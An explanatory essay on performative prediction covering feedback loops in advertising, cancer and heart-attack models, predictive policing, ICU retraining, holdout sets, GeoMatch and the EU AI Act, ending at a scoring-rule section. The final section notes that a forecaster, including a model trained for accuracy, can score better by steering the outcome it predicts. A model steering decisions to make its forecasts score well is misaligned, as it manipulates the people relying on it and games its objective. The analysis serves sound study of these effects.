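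Suppose the advertising firm's customers respond gradually, so that each round the mean return moves only halfway towards 10 + 0.25t. Retraining still approaches 13.33 units, but more slowly, and experiments become misleading. If the firm raises advertising from zero to 8 units for one round, the return rises from 10 to 11 instead of 12. The firm then calculates a slope of 0.125 and chooses 13.33 units, so it gains nothing from steering. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to show that a mixture can be stable even when the data depend on every model used so far. An organisation that wants the optimum still has to wait long enough to see the full response.

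When firms compete, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two firms advertise, and each one's mean return is 10 + 0.25 × its own advertising − 0.25 × its rival's. If both just retrain their models, each settles at 10 units of advertising with a loss of −50. If each instead anticipates the response to its own advertising and chooses its best level given the other's, both advertise 13.33 units and each has a worse loss of −44.4. Either firm would gain from steering customers if its rival's advertising stayed fixed, but both lose when both do it. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every firm trains with a no-regret method, the mixture of their models over time is stable for all of them, in the sense that no firm could improve by switching to one fixed model on the data that the mixture produced. The advertising example shows that a stable result can be better for the firms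 than the one they reach when each tries to anticipate the response.

Most real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share α<sub>t</sub> of the data at time t comes from an outside distribution P<sub>t</sub> that the model does not affect:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t .$$

This weakens the feedback. If α is the smallest such share over time, the condition for retraining to work becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. For example, retraining diverged for the firm whose mean return is 10 + 1.2t. If half of its customers always return 10 per unit, however often it advertises, the overall mean is 10 + 0.6t and retraining converges to 25 units.

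But the outside share can change the stable level over time. If the return from those customers alternates monthly between 6 and 14, the stable level alternates between 20 and 30. A firm that retrains every month on the previous month's data eventually advertises about 26 units in the months when 20 would be stable, and about 24 when 30 would be. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable point moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly but can fail when they change quickly.

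The firm may not be able to tell from its records alone which problem it has, because a rise in returns after it increases advertising could come from the advertising or from the season. Randomly varying its advertising across regions in the same month would help it separate the two effects.

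## Predictions that make themselves true or false

A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their response makes it less likely. If depositors hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the withdrawals may cause the failure. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the owner repairs it, the repair prevents the collapse. Zezulka and Genin point out that we usually want predictions of high risk to defeat themselves and predictions of low risk to come true. The hardest mistake to notice is a prediction of high risk that comes true because people acted on it, since the outcome then looks unavoidable.

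### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its forecasts match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 70 per cent of patients given a 70 per cent chance of survival do survive. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly, and is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every survivor ranks above every non-survivor.

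A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If 60 per cent of a hospital's patients survive and the model forecasts a 60 per cent chance of survival for every patient, it is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every forecast of a good model ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because the patients' ranking stays the same.

### How a harmful model can get a better score

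In an invented example, a hospital treats 100 cancer patients, 50 with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones. Seventy per cent of the slow group and 50 per cent of the fast group survive, as a model correctly forecast. Because the treatment has serious side effects, doctors reserve it for patients with the better forecast. Survival in the fast group, now untreated, falls to 20 per cent.

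| | Slow group, survivors | Fast group, survivors | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody treated | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow group treated | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55 | 0.75 |

The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 even though fifteen more people die. At first there are 60 survivors and 40 deaths, which makes 2,400 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 35 × 25 = 875 of them, the survivor comes from the slow group and the other patient from the fast group, so the model ranks them correctly. Another 1,150 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (875 + 575)/2,400, or 0.60. After the change there are 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs, of which 1,400 are correct and 925 are ties, so the AUC is 0.75. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the doctors' decision widened the gap in survival between the groups.

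The example follows one in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiation, so a hospital that gives radiotherapy to the patients with the longest expected survival selects those whose tumours tend to respond less well. The case is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

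Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors then reserve the treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. This is true however well the model ranked patients in the old records, so a good result on those records does not show that using the model is safe. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

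In this setting, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together. Whether the change in AUC is good depends on the old policy and on who gets the treatment now.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |
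| Patients with good forecasts | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this table to find out whether a model already in use did harm. They advise against relying on it to evaluate new models.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

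The last row of the table includes warnings that help prevent the outcome they predict. Suppose 50 people have a high risk of a heart attack and 50 have a low risk, and nobody takes medication. Over some years, 25 people in the high-risk group and 5 in the low-risk group have a heart attack, and a model that forecasts these rates has an AUC of 0.74. Doctors then give a drug to the next high-risk group, and only 5 of its 50 members have a heart attack.

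The model has helped to prevent 20 heart attacks, but its AUC falls to 0.50 because both groups now have heart attacks at the same rate. Its forecast of 50 per cent for the high-risk group looks far too high. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might withdraw it, and heart attacks in the high-risk group would rise again.

A drop in AUC can therefore be hard to interpret. In 2017 the American company Epic released a tool that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63, and that Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. They treat this as evidence that the tool predicted poorly, which may well be right. But early treatment in response to warnings would also lower the AUC, so an investigator would need to know what doctors did after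 receiving them.

### What stable calibration implies

Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the cancer example, because the model forecast 50 per cent survival for the fast group and only 20 per cent survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good calibration is not evidence that a model is useful either. A model may have been calibrated on the old records, with doctors now treating one group but not the other. It stays calibrated only if, in each group, the treatment has not changed or does not affect the outcome being predicted.

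If a model is calibrated before deployment, its forecast for each group equals that group's old survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast also equals the new rate, so the rate has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong if patients care about more than the predicted outcome. Suppose radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. A model that leads doctors to stop giving it to these patients spares them the side effects and remains calibrated. The proof also covers only a single yes-or-no feature. With many features, the same forecast may apply to several kinds of patients, and gains for some could cancel out losses for others.

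A hospital can also restore calibration without undoing the harm. If it updates the forecast for the fast group to 20 per cent, the model is calibrated and performatively stable, but the patients still go without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore criticise American and European medicines regulators' guidance for focusing on how well models predict after deployment. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that researchers who study fair algorithms have focused on bias and paid little attention to predictions that steer people's lives.

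### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future event in a person's life and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight with especially serious consequences. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Others help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

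They describe six problems besides the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it. The table gives an example of each, and some of the examples come from outside the eight systems.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro looks for patients with great medical needs by predicting their costs, but people with poor access to care cost less |
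| New cases differ from the training data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect calibrated model cannot give both the same rate of false alarms |
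| People cannot effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which weakened the incentive to protect them |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of all seven problems in all eight systems. In 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial, meaning it came from a closely related system or from their own analysis. For the life insurance system, it was partial for every problem. They blame this partly on the developers' secrecy. Because they chose eight high-stakes systems, the results also do not show how common these problems are elsewhere.

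In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues presumed that predictive optimisation systems were illegitimate. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they argue instead that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms", meaning that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. The 2023 draft also lists 27 questions for developers to answer before they deploy such a system.

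### Refugee placement in the Netherlands

GeoMatch fits this definition of predictive optimisation, and its Dutch version has drawn similar criticism. COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, began a project with GeoMatch's developers in 2021 to recommend one of 35 labour market regions for each refugee household. COA expects the tool to help place over 35,000 people a year. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied 35 documents that they and journalists from the investigative outlet Follow the Money obtained through freedom of information requests.

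Part of the criticism of GeoMatch concerns what it counts as success. Any job in the first 12 months after a refugee moves into housing counts, even one that lasts a single day. For a family, GeoMatch predicts the chance that at least one member finds work. Suppose a husband has an 80 per cent chance of a job in either of two regions, while his wife has a 10 per cent chance in the first and 40 per cent in the second. If their chances are independent, the family's score is 82 per cent in the first region and 88 per cent in the second. The wife's chance is four times as high in the second region, but the family's score is only 6 percentage points higher. The couple's average chance, the measure Swiss officials chose for their trial, would be 15 points higher.

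The training data also leave out people who moved between regions, because the developers could not tell which region to credit with the outcome. About 20 per cent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. Some of them probably left because the match was poor, so the remaining records may make a region look better than it is.

Alajak and colleagues also examined charts showing how much each feature contributed to the forecasts. Age, date of placement, country of origin, language and marital status ranked high, and work experience ranked low. Even around Eindhoven, a centre of the technology industry, computing experience had less than a fifth of the influence of age or marital status. They conclude that GeoMatch does not match people to regions by skill and may discriminate.

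The charts are not enough to settle this. If being young raised everyone's chance of work by 20 points in every region, age would rank high in every chart but have no effect on where single people went. Experience in computing might matter a lot for the few who have it but still rank low, because it improves few forecasts. The researchers also note that the charts list "male" but not "female". This is not a sign of bias, since one yes-or-no variable identifies both.

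Another objection is that the tool looks for the best overall plan rather than the best region for each person. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes Alajak as saying that a region goes to whoever has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there. A solver that maximises total employment doesn't follow that rule. In the small assignment near the start, Harbour went to Bashir although Ana had a better chance there, because a placement elsewhere would have lowered his chances more than hers. Still, maximising a total can favour the same group every time. If women or people from one country kept getting the weaker places, later records would show that few of them found work, and the low forecasts would seem correct.

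COA gives a more reassuring description in *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), its entry in the government's Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the tool suggests three regions and an employee decides, taking into account the refugee's social network and wishes. The agency checks monthly for discrimination and uses data on ethnicity and religion only for these checks. But the tool uses country of origin and native language, which reveal much of the same information. Alajak and colleagues add that staff cannot see the reasons for a recommendation, so they cannot explain it to a refugee or challenge it properly.

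These documents are good evidence about the tool's design, but they do not show where it sent people or how those people fared. Alajak and colleagues also did not interview refugees or caseworkers. The risk of discrimination is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

### Compared with what?

A common reply to such criticism is that the alternative may be worse. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that officials rarely test whether their written rules work. Doctors can also create a self-fulfilling prophecy without any model, by withholding treatment from patients who seem hopeless. A flaw in a model therefore counts against using it only if the alternative has less of that flaw or does better in other ways.

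The model doesn't always do better in this comparison. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. If a simple formula does equally well, defendants can at least understand and dispute it. Where nobody can predict success reliably, as with many research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard.

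In the Netherlands, COA generally placed refugees in proportion to each municipality's population before 2016. Since then, staff have interviewed refugees and recommended a region based on work, close family and medical needs. COA wants GeoMatch to raise first-year employment by 4 percentage points, or a third, which implies a starting rate of about 12 per cent. Because Dutch staff already consider work, GeoMatch may raise employment less there than it did in Switzerland, where it was compared with random placement.

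Another reply is that many predictions are used to direct help. If a school tutors the pupils most likely to drop out and the tutoring works, the prediction turns out to be false. Wang and colleagues agree that a system needs a stronger justification when it imposes burdens, such as detention, than when it gives out opportunities. But a system that directs help can also leave out people who need it. A patient who cannot get to a doctor has low medical costs, so ImpactPro may give that patient a low score, and the patient may not get a place in a support programme. The patient's costs may then stay low, as predicted.

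The purpose of the help also matters. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute, modelled on a case in Austria, about who should get scarce places in job training. One side would give them to the workers at highest risk of long-term unemployment, and the other to workers at moderate risk, arguing that training is wasted on the rest. Under the second plan, the workers at highest risk would get no training, and many would stay unemployed as forecast.

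Some researchers also reply that many decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a forecast. Wang and colleagues say they found no such decisions among the systems they studied. Zezulka and Genin accept that such decisions exist, but warn that treating other problems the same way leads to these perverse effects.

### Three ways to handle the effect

In the earlier example of patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors might withhold treatment whenever a patient's forecast is below 60 per cent. The table compares the forecasts the model could give under this rule.

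| Reported chance of survival | What doctors do | Survivors out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the old records | Withhold treatment | 10 |
| 20%, the only forecast that comes true | Withhold treatment | 10 |
| 65%, chosen for its effect on doctors | Treat | 25 |
| 50% with treatment, 20% without | Treat, given the 30-point gain | 25 |

Building the effect into the forecast means reporting the number that will be right once people have reacted to it. Here that number is 20 per cent, so the most accurate forecast leads to 15 deaths. Zezulka and Genin make the same point about pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors would send these patients home if the forecast risk were low and put them in intensive care if it were high, so either forecast would prove wrong. Only a forecast of moderate risk would come true, because patients would then receive an intermediate level of care.

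Reporting 65 per cent keeps the patients in treatment, but the number is false. Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who notice that caseworkers in Graz reserve training for people at moderate risk, and so label more unemployed women there as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers become suspicious and change how they use the scores. It also lets the modellers choose a goal that officials and the public may disagree about.

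Zezulka and Genin prefer to forecast the outcome under each action because this avoids both problems. "High risk" can mean high risk whatever the doctor does, or high risk unless the doctor steps in, and these call for opposite decisions. Giving a separate forecast for each action removes the ambiguity. The forecasts should also stay valid after publication, because they influence which action doctors choose but not what each action would achieve. This can fail, for example if doctors become careless with a patient who they know should do well under treatment.

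The main difficulty is getting the numbers. The hospital's records contain no untreated patients, so the figure of 20 per cent would have to come from a trial or another hospital. Where records include both treated and untreated patients, confounding can distort the comparison.

However the forecasts are made, someone has to check what happens when people use them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. In the cancer example, such a trial would show 45 per cent survival with the original model and 60 per cent without it, even if AUC had risen. Comparing results before and after deployment is less reliable, because treatments and patients may change for other reasons. A trial also measures only the outcomes that its designers choose. If a Dutch trial counted any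 job in the first year, it could show that more refugees had found work but not whether the work had lasted.

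## Retraining on data the system has already changed

Organisations retrain models because old records become a poor guide as conditions change. But once a model guides decisions, the new records partly reflect those decisions. They contain no outcomes for the cases the organisation rejected and altered outcomes for the cases it treated. Retraining may still converge to a stable model, but that model can be wrong about both kinds of case.

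### Missing and altered outcomes

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that a bank's later training data may therefore include only approved loans. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a forecast default risk below 10 per cent. Employees and self-employed people both have a true risk of 8 per cent, but the model estimates 5 per cent for employees and 12 per cent for the self-employed. The bank lends to employees, observes that 8 per cent of them default, and corrects its estimate. It lends nothing to the self-employed, so it collects no new data that could correct the 12 per cent estimate. The bank therefore tends to correct estimates of risk that are too low, but can keep ones that are too high indefinitely.

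Treatment changes the records in a different way. In the earlier heart attack example, a drug cut the rate in the high-risk group from 50 to 10 per cent. If the hospital retrains its model on those patients, the new model will forecast 10 per cent for similar people. Doctors who trust the forecast will stop prescribing the drug, and the rate will go back to 50 per cent.

If doctors adjust the strength of treatment to the score, retraining may settle on a moderate forecast, as in the pneumonia example. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. The score might stabilise at 30 per cent, because that score leads doctors to give milder treatment than the untreated risk would justify, which leaves the risk at 30 per cent.

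When a hospital withholds treatment because a model forecasts a low chance of survival, retraining can lower that forecast further. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Its model forecasts 9 per cent for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model forecasts zero. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital's records would not show that it could now save these patients.

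### Patrols that follow the records

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but police records start with 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Every day the only patrol goes to the district with more records and adds one incident. After 100 days the records show 160 incidents in North and 40 in South. Someone relying on these records would conclude that 80 per cent of crime happens in North, although no patrol has visited South.

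Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a less extreme rule. The patrol goes to a district chosen at random, with probability equal to that district's share of the records. They represent the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day they draw a ball, send the patrol to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

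When the districts have equal crime, North's share of the balls settles at a random level, and the starting numbers alone determine how likely each level is. With 60 balls for North and 40 for the other district, the final share averages 60 per cent and lies between about 50 and 70 per cent in 95 per cent of runs. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. More patrols make the share steadier but don't bring it closer to the 50 per cent that would match the crime rates.

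If crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. At those rates, if each district starts with 50 records and the police keep every record, the district with more crime would typically take billions of years to get 90 per cent of patrols. This happens much faster when the rates are further apart or when the system drops old records.

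"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" describes simulations of Oakland that used estimated rates of drug use and let old records disappear over time. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime rates would have sent 56.7 per cent to the district with the most past incidents and the rest to the district with the second most. When the system learned only from crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first district. Reports from residents reduce the error, because people can report crimes wherever the police are. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60 per cent of patrols.

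Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit a district. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in North and 10 in South, and find one crime a day in each. Discarding 90 per cent of the incidents from North and 10 per cent of those from South leaves nine from each. The police lose 82 of their 100 records, but the remaining records are in the right ratio. Inverse probability weighting uses the same principle and keeps every record.

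The team also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that assumes crimes trigger further crimes, as earthquakes trigger aftershocks. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the true rates. Adding it made them vary around the true rates, though they were still noisy. The patrols were simulated, so the results show how a feedback loop can arise but not how large it has been in any city that used the software. The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate. If officers search more aggressively in one district, the corrected records will still be biased.

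### Retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when hospitals retrain models that have already influenced care (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, 2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how often the treatment worked, then changed the outcomes in the records to match.

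They set each model to flag 90 per cent of the patients who would have the outcome. They then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it left unflagged.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | It lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use | It lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity |
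| Using both models at the same time | Each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent |

When a model's warning leads staff to save a patient, the hospital's records show someone who looked likely to die but survived. A model trained on many such records links the warning signs less strongly with death, so it has to flag more patients to catch the same share of deaths. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a model that predicts kidney injury can distort the data used to train a model that predicts death.

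The ranges are wide because the damage depends on how closely doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single way of updating models seems to work everywhere.

Retraining can still help when the changes come from outside the system. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had an average AUC of 0.875, and retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. Replaying old records tests how well retraining handles changes such as the pandemic, but it cannot show what happens when doctors act on the model's forecasts.

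There is less evidence about feedback effects in hospitals that use such models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review of prediction models in clinical use, found that studies of their impact consistently reported success, but that the models often had a high risk of bias and seemed to lack a plan for updating. A hospital without such a plan may not notice that its own treatment decisions have changed the data.

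### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record each recommendation, what staff did and, if the action was chosen partly by chance, its probability. Eskenazi, in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, quotes Vaid's advice that hospitals track every patient affected by a model's predictions. Keeping these records takes staff time, and they may still be incomplete. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most British health services lack the necessary digital systems. Even with good records, it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate.

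Records alone don't show the outcomes of actions that nobody took, so the organisation has to explore, which means sometimes choosing at random. Suppose the police send their patrol to a randomly chosen district on one day in ten and otherwise follow the records. After 100 days, North typically has 95 new incidents and South has 5. Retraining on these totals would still favour North. But if the police have recorded that North had a 95 per cent chance of a patrol each day and South a 5 per cent chance, they can divide each total by its probability and get 100 for both districts. The drawbacks are that patrols ignore the forecast on ten days and that the estimate for South rests on only five visits.

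A bank can calculate how much exploration would cost. Suppose it earns 500 francs on each repaid loan and loses 4,500 francs on each default, so that it breaks even at a default rate of 10 per cent. It could lend to a random 400 of its 2,000 self-employed applicants. If their true default rate is 12 per cent, the test costs about 40,000 francs. If it is 8 per cent, lending to all 2,000 would earn about 200,000 francs a year that the bank now gives up. The margin of error on 400 loans is about 3 percentage points, so a smaller test might not settle the question. The calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who default on loans they would not otherwise have received.

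Another option is to train the model on outcomes under a stated action, such as the risk of a heart attack without the drug. Training only on untreated patients doesn't remove confounding. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that if treatment is added as a feature, the model may associate it with higher risk, because sicker patients get more treatment. The analyst therefore needs a causal estimate and data that can support one.

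A holdout group avoids the need for such an estimate. The organisation chooses some people at random, makes decisions about them without the model, and retrains only on their outcomes. People in a hospital's holdout group can still get every treatment, but their doctors don't see the model's score. The new model therefore predicts the risk under ordinary care, which may differ from the risk without treatment. The holdout can fail if doctors learn which patients tend to score highly and use that knowledge when treating the holdout group.

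### How large a holdout should be

A larger holdout gives a better model but leaves more people without its help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N people as

$$\ell(n)=k_1 n+k_2(n)\,(N-n),$$

where n is the size of the holdout, k<sub>1</sub> is the average cost for a person in it, and k<sub>2</sub>(n) is the average cost for everybody else when the model has learned from n people. Suppose k<sub>2</sub>(n) = c + a/n, so that the extra cost of an imperfect model halves when the holdout doubles. Setting the derivative to zero gives

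$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the cost is measured in cases of illness, with N = 90,000, a = 1 and k<sub>1</sub> − c = 0.01. Not having a perfect score then causes one extra case per 100 people.

| Size of holdout | Extra cases in the holdout | Extra cases from an imperfect model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 9 | 99 |

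The best holdout size is 3,000. If the population were four times as large, the best holdout would be only twice as large, so big health systems can hold out a smaller share of their patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method for choosing a holdout size to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a score to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one version of the method gave a holdout of 10,271 pregnancies, or about 2.6 per cent, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. The researchers advise erring slightly on the large side, because outcomes can worsen faster below the best size than above it. The figures depend on published averages and synthetic patients, so a health service would need its own data to choose a size.

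They also prove that the extra cost of errors grows more slowly than the population if a health service uses holdouts and updates its model often enough. If the service never updates the model, or retrains it on patients whose care the model influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes that conditions drift and that the service has no better information about treatment, so good treatment records could make a holdout less necessary.

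### When withholding a score is defensible

Chislett and colleagues compare two models. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners can see the scores, which the system updates monthly, but they also rely on much else they know about a patient. Withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm, so a holdout may be acceptable. The Epic sepsis tool updates its forecasts every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, and treatment within minutes can save a life. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, and that patients this ill could not properly consent.

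This argument assumes that the alerts help. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, or uncertainty about whether a treatment is better than the alternative. That uncertainty can exist when a hospital first installs a model, and the low AUC found for Epic's tool in 2021 gave hospitals a reason to question its benefit. A trial at that stage is easier to defend than a permanent holdout for a tool known to be useful.

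The case for a holdout, even when the tool is useful, is that the alternatives also cause harm. A model left unchanged goes out of date, and retraining it on outcomes it has already altered can lead doctors to undertreat high-risk patients. A holdout limits the disadvantage to the small group who go without the tool, but they bear it for the benefit of others.

Asking for volunteers lets people choose but gives a biased sample, because some kinds of people volunteer more than others. If whole hospitals are chosen at random, all patients in a hospital get the same care, but that care depends on where they live. Random selection without consent gives the best data but may damage trust. Chislett and colleagues therefore want patients and clinicians to help decide.

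### Separating the system's effect from other changes

A holdout also shows how much of a change the system caused. Suppose 30 per cent of high-risk patients had a complication before a hospital introduced its model. A year later, the rate is 24 per cent in the holdout and 15 per cent among patients whose doctors see the score. The 6-point fall in the holdout comes from outside changes, such as better surgery, and the further 9-point difference is the effect of using the model. A model that still forecasts 30 per cent is therefore 6 points too high, although a comparison with only the patients whose doctors see the score would put the error at 15.

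If a holdout is not possible, Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. Let D be the outcome, A an alert, and I the treatment. If CE(I) is the average effect of treatment on the risk of the outcome among the people who received it, the effect of the model is

$$\mathrm{CE}(M)=\mathrm{CE}(I_{\text{after}})\,P(I_{\text{after}})-\mathrm{CE}(I_{\text{before}})\,P(I_{\text{before}}),$$

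and the share of alerts that would have been right without the model's influence is

$$P(D\mid A)-\frac{\mathrm{CE}(M)}{P(A)}.$$

Suppose the model raises an alert for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 200 have the outcome. The alerts seem to be right 20 per cent of the time. But the model has led doctors to treat 200 patients instead of 100, and treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, so treating the extra 100 patients prevented 40 cases. Without the extra treatment, 80 of the 200 alerts, or 40 per cent, would have been right.

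The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment really lowers the risk by 20 points, the correct figure is 30 per cent. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. It recovered the true values in simulations, including one in which another new test also led doctors to treat more patients. However, Ansari and colleagues have not reported results from a hospital.

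### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

In the 2024 text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that a system's biased results feed into the data it uses later, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The rule does not prescribe a method, so a developer could use exploration, a holdout or weights. It is unclear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed in use until its developer replaces it with a retrained version.

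These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

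The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, partly to catch problems in systems that keep learning. But its preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces from this monitoring. If patrol records fall under that exclusion, a developer may not have the data it needs to detect a policing feedback loop.

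## Forecasters who gain by steering the decision

If an organisation pays an expert for accurate forecasts, the expert can earn more by forecasting better or by steering the organisation towards an outcome that is easier to forecast. A model trained for accuracy may also be able to score better by steering, if its forecasts affect the outcomes it is scored on. Changing how the organisation scores or pays the forecaster can often remove the gain from steering, but every method has a drawback.

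### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome, and the forecaster tries to make that number as high as possible. A common rule for a yes-or-no event is 1 − (y − p)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

$$q\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr]+(1-q)\bigl[1-p^2\bigr]=1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2.$$

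The last term is zero when p equals q and lowers the score otherwise, so an honest forecast is best. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one.

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. An honest expert expects to score 0.75 on a coin toss and 1 on a certainty. This difference doesn't matter if the expert can't influence the event. But Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, so an expert with influence gains by making the outcome more predictable.

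### When the forecast decides the action

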